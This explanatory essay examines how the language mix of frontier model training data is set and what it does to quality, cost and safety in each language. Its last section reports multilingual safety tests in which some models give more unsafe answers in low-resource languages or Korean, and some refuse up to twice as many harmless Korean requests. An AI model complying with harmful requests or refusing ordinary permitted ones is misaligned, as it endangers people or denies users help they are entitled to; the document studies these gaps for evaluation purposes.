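# Who should decide the language mix of frontier model training data

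## How the language mix of a model is set

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. To train it, its developer gathers a very large collection of writing, called a corpus, and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the corpus reasonably well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. In the industry, "frontier models" means the most capable ones at any given time.

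The text available for training comes in many languages, in very unequal amounts. Before training starts, the developer filters out some of it, repeats some of it, and buys or generates more. The model's language mix is each language's share of the final text. This mix affects how well the model works in each language, and quite possibly how safely it behaves in that language and whose assumptions it picks up. At present the developer alone sets the mix. Whether anyone else should have a say depends partly on which decisions determine it and when they are made.

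Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model that set the pattern for most later ones, was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2026) reports 14 to 36 trillion for more recent publicly documented models. Nearly all of these tokens are used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model only learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A language with little usable digital text is called low-resource, however many people speak it, and a language with plenty is called high-resource.

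### What the crawl brings in

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and a large share of those pages comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its April 2026 crawl contained 2.19 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026). The foundation also runs a language detector over the pages and publishes the totals, which are the closest thing to a public measure of natural supply, the text that exists in each language before anyone reweights it. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%.

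*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, lists each language's share of pages in a crawl from earlier that year alongside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column here shows the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages (%) | Percentage points per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 2.7 |
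| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 6.5 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 10 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share, though Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. English has the largest share in total, but Czech and Icelandic have roughly four times as much per speaker. The gap seems to follow wealth and whether people write online in the language. Tagalog, for example, is near the bottom because the Philippine web is largely in English. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) likewise describes the languages of low- and middle-income countries as underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

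These are percentages of a crawl, and the web itself may have a different mix. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that only about 20% of all web pages are in English, with Chinese at 19%, Hindi at 3.8% and Arabic at 3.7%. W3Techs, a survey firm that counts websites instead of pages, put English near 50% in July 2026. Nobody has a census to settle the matter. But if the observatory is even roughly right, the crawler's selection of pages removes most of Chinese's share before any AI company processes the text.

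The first people to shape the mix mostly work outside the AI companies. The foundation picks the addresses where its crawler starts, and volunteers can propose sites. In *Q2 2026 Update*, its executive director, Rich Skrenta (2026), lists better representation of overlooked languages among the foundation's aims. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, counted 67 contributors and just over 4,700 added addresses in languages other than English. That is few compared with two billion pages, although one good address can lead a crawler to many more. Site owners also influence the mix, because they can refuse crawlers. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used web corpus, and that outright blocks fall hardest on the better sources. A language with only a dozen good news sites probably can't absorb those losses the way one with thousands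 can. The big AI companies also run their own crawlers, and outsiders know little about which languages those reach.

### Sorting, filtering and removing duplicates

From here on, the developer's own data engineers do most of the choosing, or else the makers of whatever ready-made corpus they download.

Setting a model's language mix first requires knowing what language each page is in. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognises 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. Accuracy also varies among the languages it recognises. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a language identification benchmark covering 109 languages, came with examples of real errors. A detector labelled a French list of hotel ratings as Maltese, and an English citation with a Nigerian author's name as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

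Mistakes of this sort barely affect the data for a large language but can ruin the data for a small one. French has 4.61% of crawled pages and Maltese 0.003%, a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. If a detector mislabels one French page in 1,500 as Maltese, about half of the "Maltese" collection is French. A 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, which Langlais and colleagues cite, found that less than half of the text was usable in many multilingual datasets, and that 15 sources had no usable text. The errors also distort the supply figures. *M-GATE* warns that the shares of languages in non-Latin scripts are probably too low.

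The next step, quality filtering, involves the most judgement. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report of a model for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, describes the rules in unusual detail. The model's developers discard any page that is shorter than 200 characters or contains curly brackets or the word "javascript". They cut paragraphs in which more than 40% of the characters are capitals or more than a fifth of the words have no letters. They also use a perplexity filter, a small statistical model that flags text unlike its own training text. Finally, they score every page from 0 to 5 for educational value and keep the best pages for the last part of training.

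Several of these neutral-looking rules fit some languages better than others. Two hundred characters of Chinese hold far more information than two hundred of German, so the length rule removes Chinese pages whose content would be long enough to keep in German. The rule about capitals does nothing in Arabic or Hindi, which have none. The developers trained the educational score on the ratings of an English-language classifier, translated into the other languages, so it ranks pages in Irish and Bulgarian by an English idea of what counts as educational. It is hard to say how much this harms any particular language without comparing the scores with native speakers' ratings.

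*FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus project covering more than a thousand languages, adjusts its filtering thresholds to statistics of each language. Designing a pipeline by hand for every language doesn't scale, and one fixed pipeline risks filtering many of them wrongly. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for others, went further in *ÜberWeb* (2026) and built separate filters for each of 13 languages besides English. Tailoring filters to a language costs money, and people fund that work when they expect a return.

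Developers remove duplicates before or after filtering, because much web text is repeated and the corpora they combine overlap. For its lower-resource languages, the EuroLLM team merged four existing collections and then removed the duplicates. The languages likely to shrink most are those whose web text consists largely of the same religious texts, software menus and templated encyclopedia articles. Arguably they lose little of value, since the copies add nothing new for the model to learn, but their raw page counts overstate how much distinct text they have.

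### Reweighting

If the developer stopped here, the mix would follow supply, with English far ahead. Most don't stop. They change the odds with which training draws text from each language, and the commonest formula is temperature sampling. With n tokens available in a language,

share = n^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of n^(1/T) over all languages).

The developer chooses the value of T. At T = 1, every language keeps its natural share of the data. As T grows, the shares move closer together, and at very large T they are nearly equal.

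Take three languages with 900, 99 and 1 billion tokens. Their natural shares are 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. Set T at 3.3, so that the exponent is about 0.303. Then 900 to that power is 7.86, 99 gives 4.02, and 1 stays 1. They add up to 12.88, and dividing each by the sum gives about 61%, 31% and 8%. (Counting in billions or in single tokens makes no difference, since the unit cancels.)

| T | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language | Passes over the smallest language's text in a run of 1,000 billion tokens |
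|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 24% | 2.4% | 24 |
| 3.3 | 61% | 31% | 8% | 78 |
| very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 333 |

In the last column, the smallest language gets about 8 per cent of the 1,000 billion tokens, or roughly 78 billion. Only one billion tokens of text are available in that language, so the model would read the same text 78 times and start to memorise it. *ÜberWeb* describes temperature sampling as a standard rule of thumb that often leads to such overfitting in low-resource languages. A developer who wants to favour a small language must cap the repetition or find more text.

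UniMax, a method from 2023, caps how many times a model trains on the same text. Suppose the cap is four passes, a number chosen only for illustration. UniMax goes from the smallest language to the largest, giving each an equal part of the remaining budget or as much as the cap allows, whichever is less. The smallest language has one billion tokens of text, so it gets 4 billion of the 1,000 billion in the budget, or 0.4%, instead of a third. The middle language has 99 billion, so it gets 396 billion, or 39.6%, instead of half of the remaining 996 billion. The largest gets the other 600 billion, which is less than one full pass over its text. The smallest language now has four times its natural share, compared with 78 times under temperature sampling.

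Researchers use both methods. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) set T at 3.3 for experiments with 30 languages. *MoTo* (2026), a study of tokenizers, used UniMax for a small corpus of 105 billion tokens that is 40% English, 4.5% Chinese, 4.2% German, 2.2% Danish and 2.1% Farsi. Danish has a slightly larger share than Farsi, which has many times as many speakers. The round 40% for English looks hand-picked, and Foroutan and colleagues fixed English at the same figure in one series of runs.

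Larger developers often skip the formula and set shares after trial runs. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), the developers continued pretraining a finished model on a blend of 55% English and 45% Indian languages, tested it in each language, and used the results to plan how to divide the Indian part. They planned to give Telugu 16%, Tamil 15%, Kannada 13%, Marathi 8%, and Hindi, Gujarati, Malayalam and Bengali 12% each. Hindi has several times as many speakers as any of the three languages with larger shares, but the model was already fairly good at Hindi, and the trial had brought no gain there. Dividing the data this way is sensible engineering, but it doesn't take into account how many people each language serves.

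### Adding licensed and synthetic text

The other way around the repetition problem is to get more text. Some of it is offline or on parts of the web that crawlers miss. Companies license archives from publishers, usually on undisclosed terms. Langlais and colleagues assembled about two trillion tokens of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text, including digitised books, newspapers, and court and company filings, that overlaps very little with the usual web corpora. Only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens in it. A language benefits from this approach if libraries have scanned their holdings in it and a government publishes in it in bulk. Most of the languages that do well are European.

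Synthetic data, text that a model has written or translated, has no such limit. It already makes up a good part of some corpora. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts its share at around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4. Developers decide which languages get synthetic data, so they can use it to narrow or widen the gaps between languages. The EuroLLM team translated a collection of synthetic textbook-style documents into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese and Russian, all of which already had plenty of text.

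Nvidia, the chip maker, also trains models and releases them openly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how its engineers translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, including small ones such as Bodo and Santali, producing 2.83 trillion tokens. For the twelve largest languages, a single model translated each document, checked the result against the source and scored it from 0 to 100. Anything under 75 went back for a rewrite and a second check. The engineers concede that a model grading its own translations may score them too high.

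*ÜberWeb* counts about 25 billion tokens in the Hindi part of FineWeb2, while Nvidia's translated Hindi comes to 149 billion in Hindi script alone. The two counts use different tokenizers, so the ratio of six to one is loose, but most of the Hindi now available to model developers was clearly translated from English. At the reported rate of 0.335 hours on one graphics chip per million English tokens, translating the Hindi portion would take roughly 40,000 chip-hours before quality checks, an amount that a company of Nvidia's size can easily afford.

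Nvidia used very little of the text it had made. The extra training stage for its Super model used 100 billion tokens, of which 10% were in Indian languages, counting both natural and synthetic text. The engineers call this share a practical allocation. In trial runs on a smaller model, larger shares had further improved results in the Indian languages, but by less each time. Scarcity of Indian-language text was therefore no longer the limit, and people at the company decided how much improvement was enough.

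### What published mixes look like

Few developers publish a full table of their language mix. The makers of the leading commercial models offer only general wording in legal disclosures, so outsiders infer frontier practice by analogy from open models and from companies that sell or give away data.

*MrBERT* (2026) gives the most complete recent breakdown by language, though its models analyse text rather than write it. English makes up 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion training tokens, or 67%. Spanish follows with 8.6%, then German with 2.9% and French with 2.8%. Hungarian makes up 2.0%, well above Italian at 1.2%, and Irish, an official language of the European Union, makes up 0.01%.

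Among general-purpose models, *ÜberWeb* reports a training run of one trillion tokens with about 8% for all 13 non-English languages together. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports 7.2% for German in the main training phase. The developers call this a deliberate over-representation, since the Nvidia recipe they started from, that of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), gave 5% to 19 languages combined. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a later and much larger model, Nvidia cut the list to 11 languages, dropping Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Polish, Russian, Swedish and Thai. The passage that names the 11 doesn't include a reason for the change.

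Other developers inherit such decisions. Nvidia publishes much of its training data, and *Motif 3* (2026) takes about 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens from that data, adding Korean and other text. The German-English model also takes most of its web text from Nvidia's releases. Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, was trained partly on DatologyAI's corpus. A Thai speaker who wanted to complain about a model's language mix would therefore often have to find out first which company set it.

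Token percentages are a poor way to compare languages, because most tokenizers split text in some languages into many more tokens than equivalent text in others. When Nvidia translated 118 billion tokens of English into Hindi, the result was 149 billion tokens, while 109 billion tokens of English became 320 billion in Odia. Two languages with equal token shares may therefore differ by a factor of two or more in how much content their text contains.

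The mix also changes during training. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a multilingual model trained on 5.1 trillion tokens in four stages, cut English web text and increased Chinese text in the second stage, and added synthetic text in many languages only in the last. When a developer saves its best text for late in training, that text may affect the model more than its share of the data suggests. Post-training has its own mix, which for EuroLLM is 60% English, 20% other languages, and 20% code, mathematics and science.

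Outsiders can only partly see who inside a company makes these decisions. The technical reports describe pretraining teams making them by balancing quality, variety and test scores. The list of languages to support looks more like a business decision. According to *M-GATE*, Korean and Arabic get dedicated post-training and testing from every major frontier lab, while Czech and Indonesian, which have more pages in the crawl, do not.

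### When a technical choice becomes a public one

A developer makes thousands of technical choices for each model, and hardly anyone thinks the public should vote on choices such as how large a correction the model makes after each batch of text. The language mix has to pass three tests to be an exception.

A language's share of the training data must materially affect people outside the company. Raising or lowering it would have to noticeably change the quality, safety or political slant of the answers that the language's speakers get. If better filtering of the same amount of text would do as much, the share is the wrong thing to argue about.

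Those people must also be unable to avoid or influence the choice easily. Someone who can switch to a rival model, or whose government can train an open model further on local text, is less exposed to it than someone with only one usable product. People who know English can also avoid it by asking in English.

Outside intervention in the language mix is justified only if it would do more good than harm. Disclosure rules, community control over texts, publicly funded models and compulsory language shares all have drawbacks, and some could leave the speakers they are meant to help with a worse model or none at all. Even if the mix does people real harm that they can't avoid, it might still be right to leave the decision with the developer if every available remedy would be worse.

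## What the mix does to ability in each language

A model has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and developers can afford only so much training, so adding Tamil text can make a model worse in English. Researchers use the term "curse of multilinguality" for the claim that adding languages to a model of fixed size makes it worse in each of them. Cross-lingual transfer, improvement in one language that comes from training on another, has the opposite effect. The more it offsets the loss, the less the interests of speakers of different languages conflict.

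Most experiments on the effects of the language mix measure loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If loss rises by 0.1, the model gives about 10% less probability, on average, to the token that comes next.

### How much English is too much

Foroutan and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages and varied the share of English. In one series, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. Loss in the other languages barely changed until English reached about 40% of the data, then rose. In another series, they kept the non-English data at 90 billion tokens and added English to it. Even when English made up 60% of the total, the models did about as well in the other languages as before.

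At 60% English, the first series had 40 billion tokens for all the other languages combined, and the second had 90 billion. Only the first did harm, so the likely cause was a shortage of text in those languages, not the presence of English. A percentage is therefore of little use without the total. A developer with 15 trillion tokens could make 90% of them English and still have 1.5 trillion for the rest, about 17 times the non-English total in the second series. But bigger models may well need more text in each language, so their threshold is probably higher than a few tens of billions of tokens.

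Scores on multilingual tests held up even where loss got worse. This is weak evidence that ability was unharmed, because models this small often do little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so a modest decline in ability may not show in their scores.

The EPFL group also raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400 in a 3-billion-parameter model, with English fixed at 40 billion tokens. When the other languages kept their natural shares, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the average English test score fell from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error. With temperature sampling, which gives small languages a larger share, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1.

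The result at natural shares was presumably flat because the 375 extra languages brought too little text to displace much of the text in other languages. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the damage under temperature sampling to the noisy text of the smallest languages, which training repeats too often. When they kept the amount of text in the existing languages constant, the damage shrank, so part of it came from taking text away from larger languages.

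### The price of another language

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated what an extra language costs. They carried out 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted scaling laws to the results. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. Theirs for the curse of multilinguality is

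L = L∞ + A·K^φ ÷ N^α + B·K^ψ ÷ D^β.

L is the loss in one language. L∞ is the lowest possible loss, which comes from the part of the text that no model could predict. The next term is the loss from limited capacity. It falls as the number of parameters, N, grows, and α sets how fast. K is the number of languages, so a positive φ means that each added language makes the capacity shortage worse. The last term is the loss from limited data, where D is the number of tokens in the language being measured. A negative ψ means that text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in this one. The constants A and B scale the two terms.

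The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a developer doubles the number of languages but keeps the model's size and the text per language the same, the capacity term grows by about 8% (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08) and the data term shrinks by about 3%. The curse of multilinguality is therefore mild, and transfer between languages offsets part of it.

If the number of languages doubles, keeping the same amount of text per language requires twice as much text overall. If the total stays fixed, each language gets half as much as before. The published results imply a β of about 0.15, at which the data term also grows by about 8%.

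*ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a short account of the same research, estimates that doubling the number of languages without any loss of quality requires 1.18 times the model size and 1.66 times the total text. Each language then has 83% of the text it had before, and transfer between languages makes up the difference. Training cost is roughly proportional to model size times text, so it rises by a factor of about 1.96, which means the new languages cost about as much as the old ones did.

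That estimate comes from runs with up to 50 languages and equal amounts of text in each, and the formula leaves out the effect of repeating text. Nobody trains a frontier model on as much Yoruba as English, and there isn't enough Yoruba text to do so. The formula is best read as a guide to what happens among languages with plenty of text.

Developers can also add capacity without much more computation by using a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded small models from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language constant. Loss in the original 12 languages rose by an average of 0.080 in ordinary models, but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts.

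They also found that an average can hide losses in individual languages. When they went from 50 languages to 200 in one setting, 1.92 times the original computation returned the average loss of the first 50 languages to its earlier level, but 32 of those 50 were still worse off. Matching or beating the old result in all 50 took 2.32 times the computation. A developer could therefore truthfully report that average multilingual quality had held steady after an expansion, even though most of the original languages had got worse. More computation can apparently offset much of the competition between languages, but someone still has to decide whether to stop at 1.92 times or go on to 2.32.

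In principle, adding languages to a model may not have to weaken its ability in the others. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) argues that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 to 1,000 languages would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The paper also reports that ability does decline in practice as languages are added, and that the decline varies with data and computation. The theoretical result covers only what is possible for one part of a model, and training may never find such an efficient arrangement.

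### Choosing the shares

ATLAS's K counts every added language alike, but some languages are much better training partners than others. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages, half and half, and compared them with models trained on one language alone. By their formula, a model trained on a pair needed on average about 12% more text in the target language to do as well as it would alone if the two languages shared a script, and about 20% more if they didn't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return. The researchers measured only some of the pairs directly and estimated the others from runs that used less compute.

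Studies disagree on whether a language's loss depends on which other languages are in the mix. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues) proposed that loss in a language family depends only on that family's own share, in which case Polish speakers would need to look only at the Slavic share. In *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), most of them at ByteDance, held Arabic at 10% of a five-language mix and found that its loss changed substantially depending on which of the other languages dominated. The effect was strong when a language's share was small and faded as the share grew. The rule may therefore work well enough for languages with large shares, but it's a poor guide for languages with small ones, whose shares people are most likely to dispute.

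Guo and colleagues built a method called CLIMB around this finding. It gives each language an effective share, which is the amount of text a single-language model would need to reach the same loss, divided by the total text in the mix. If Arabic makes up 10% of the text but has an effective share of 15%, the other languages have contributed the extra five points. The developer estimates these effects from six small training runs per language. CLIMB then calculates the effective shares at which a little more text would reduce the weighted loss equally in every language, and searches for actual shares that come close to this balance while maximizing the total of the effective shares.

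The developer chooses an importance weight for each language, and CLIMB takes these weights as given. With β at 0.4, roughly the value that Longpre and colleagues found for Hindi alone, doubling a language's weight raises its target by about 64% before all the targets are scaled to add up to 100%. The optimisation that follows can't determine whether Bengali should count as much as German.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in 16 languages, each with a different mix. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

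| Test | Natural shares | Equal shares | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, many languages | 30.2 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| Easier science questions | 56.3 | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| Translation | 48.5 | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| General knowledge, Chinese | 32.1 | 34.8 | 33.7 |

The gap between the best and worst mix is three or four points, even though natural and equal shares are about as different as two mixes can be. Most of these scores are averages, so individual languages may have gained or lost more. CLIMB's advantage over the other mixes averaged 3.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model. As the amount of training text grew, the best shares shifted from simpler or less-resourced languages towards more complex and diverse ones, so a ratio that suits this year's model could be wrong for the next.

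### Better text instead of more

A model can improve in a language without that language getting a larger share of the training data. In *ÜberWeb: Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), DatologyAI argues that many of the losses blamed on the curse of multilinguality come from bad data and can be fixed.

In one experiment, engineers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. When they improved only the English half, by filtering and selecting text and having models rewrite some of it, test scores rose for 12 of the 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. Spanish, French and German gained about twice as much as Hindi and Arabic, and Bengali didn't gain. When they improved both halves, scores in the other language were 16.9% higher than with neither half improved. Better text in the other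 language also raised English scores by 1.2%.

The shares stayed at 50% each. The tests and models differ too much for a close comparison, but 16.9% is several times what CLIMB gained from better ratios. For these languages at least, campaigners might do better to ask developers how they filter the text than how much of it they use.

DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The experiments also leave much of the curse untested. Each model was trained on only two languages, so we can infer little about models trained on 200. A better test would start with well-curated text, keep adding languages, and check whether ability in the earlier ones declined. All 13 languages also have fairly large amounts of text, and even Hindi, which has the least, has billions of tokens. I trust the general direction of the effect more than its size, because the EPFL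 group, which doesn't sell curation, also blames noisy data for part of the damage.

### From small models to frontier ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Foroutan and colleagues say their models are far below frontier scale, and they didn't study post-training. DatologyAI says that Trinity Large, a much larger model trained partly on DatologyAI's data, does very well in many languages for the computation it used. But there was no comparison run, so it's unclear how much of that is due to the language data.

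Larger models have less interference between languages, as Longpre and colleagues found for pairs that interfered with each other in small models. But longer training weakens transfer between languages. Guo and colleagues saw transfer shrink steadily as they raised the total from 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. In the largest models of the main mixture-of-experts experiment, training on 200 languages at first helped the original 12 and later hurt them, though using more experts delayed the change. Frontier developers use far bigger models and far more text, and nobody has published an experiment at that scale that separates the two effects. Major languages probably hardly compete at that scale, but small languages probably can't count on transfer from large ones continuing to grow.

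Competition between languages for a model's capacity should matter more in the small, cheap models that companies offer alongside their best ones. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) describes this curse as affecting smaller models disproportionately. People who use a model on a phone, or who can't pay for the best one, may therefore face a bigger gap between languages than tests of the best model show.

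None of these experiments measures the gap between languages in a current frontier model, and we can't calculate it from scaling laws, because a difference in loss doesn't translate directly into wrong answers. Tests of small released models weakly suggest that the developer's priorities matter. Guo and colleagues compared Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.2. On a general-knowledge exam in Chinese, Qwen scored 45.2% and Llama 30.5%, a lead of almost 15 points. On similar exams in Japanese and Vietnamese, Qwen led by only 6 or 7 points. Qwen is the larger model, which could explain a lead in all three languages. The additional 8 points in Chinese probably reflect the effort Alibaba put into Chinese, although the exams aren't identical and the language mix is only one part of that effort.

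### Scarce text and bad text

For most of the world's languages, the shares a developer chooses matter less than how little text is available. The corpus behind ATLAS has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Speakers of a small language can't easily train their own model from scratch either. Longpre and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on a single language overtook one that started from a multilingual model only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even 144 billion tokens would mean training on all the Hindi in that corpus 18 times, or all the Swahili 187 times. For Swahili, the only sensible option is to continue training somebody else's multilingual model, so its speakers inherit whatever mix that model's developer chose.

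Some of the scarce text is also worthless. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and, until recently, had its own edition of Wikipedia. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how people who didn't speak the language had filled much of it with machine translations containing grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. It draws on MIT Technology Review's 2025 article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

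In a language like Greenlandic, Wikipedia can be one of the largest bodies of text online. A model trained on its badly written pages learns bad Greenlandic, somebody uses the model to write more pages, and the next crawl collects those too. Nobody in these accounts measured how much worse this makes a model, but the mechanism fits what the EPFL group saw with noisy data. Raising a small language's share can therefore make a model worse at that language, since temperature sampling would repeat the same faulty text dozens of times during training.

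Members of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, they did so because only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and because machine-made nonsense could misrepresent the language. Closing it removes a source of bad text without adding to the supply of well-written Greenlandic.

Machine translation can still help when the translator is good. *ÜberWeb* reports that adding translations of carefully chosen English documents improved scores in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic by an average of 5.1%, while translations of random English documents did little. Those three languages have enough text for a model to learn to translate into them reasonably well. Greenlandic has much less text, so it needs translated data far more, but the translations are also much worse.

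### What a token buys

Languages also have to share the tokenizer's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and pieces of words that it can use. The tokenizer in the EPFL experiments has 131,000 entries, and one of the corpora covers 1,834 languages, so an equal split would give each language about 71 entries. Tokenizer builders usually choose the entries from a sample of text, so common languages get whole words while rare ones get fragments. A longer list would help, but it would take up more memory. Longpre and colleagues found that a multilingual vocabulary also made training less efficient, most of all for English.

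More fragments mean more tokens for the same content. At a flat price per token, an Odia speaker using the tokenizer from Nvidia's translation project would pay nearly three times as much as an English speaker for the same text. The model could also process only about a third as much of a long document at once. *ÜberWeb* reports a similar gap for another tokenizer, with about 2,500 tokens per Bengali web page and 800 per Spanish one, though differences in page length may explain some of the gap.

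The mix may also make responses slower in some languages. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. When the small model is poor in a language, the large one rejects more of its drafts and the time saved disappears. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* predicts that small models diverge most from large ones in low-resource languages, and warns that people writing in languages other than English may get far slower answers.

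## How far safety varies by language, and why

Developers use largely English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, and rely on the refusals carrying over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4's safeguards were much weaker in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Newer tests give conflicting results on how much of that gap remains.

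### The gap in frontier models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, repeated an older test called MultiJail on 13 models in ten languages. It collected 81,900 responses. On average, 24.5% of answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table shows the difference for each model.

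| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, compared with high-resource ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |

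The top three models account for the whole average difference, and the other ten average almost exactly zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap has largely closed in frontier models. They also write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point, which is true for OpenAI and Anthropic, but their list has Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8.

The paper has two other errors. It dates all 13 models to 2025 and 2026, but Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024. It also reports that the average difference of 2.3 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), but a test that counted each response separately, with roughly 25,000 in the low-resource languages and 33,000 in the high-resource ones, would have found it highly significant. Neither error changes the main pattern, that the gap depends heavily on the model.

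A small gap means only that a model is about equally safe in both groups of languages, and it may be unsafe in both. The gap can also be small because the model is too weak in some languages to give useful answers, including harmful ones. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which some models gave more harmful answers in English than in low-resource languages, partly for this reason.

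Most of *ROK-FORTRESS* compares English and Korean more closely, using 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. When the researchers asked for harmful help in plain words, the five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. The five general-purpose open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, complied 6 points more often in Korean. Some models also refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English. Korean speakers may therefore find one company's model too cautious and another's not cautious enough.

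### Open-weight models and smaller languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts: 251 tested resistance to manipulation, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated this set, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

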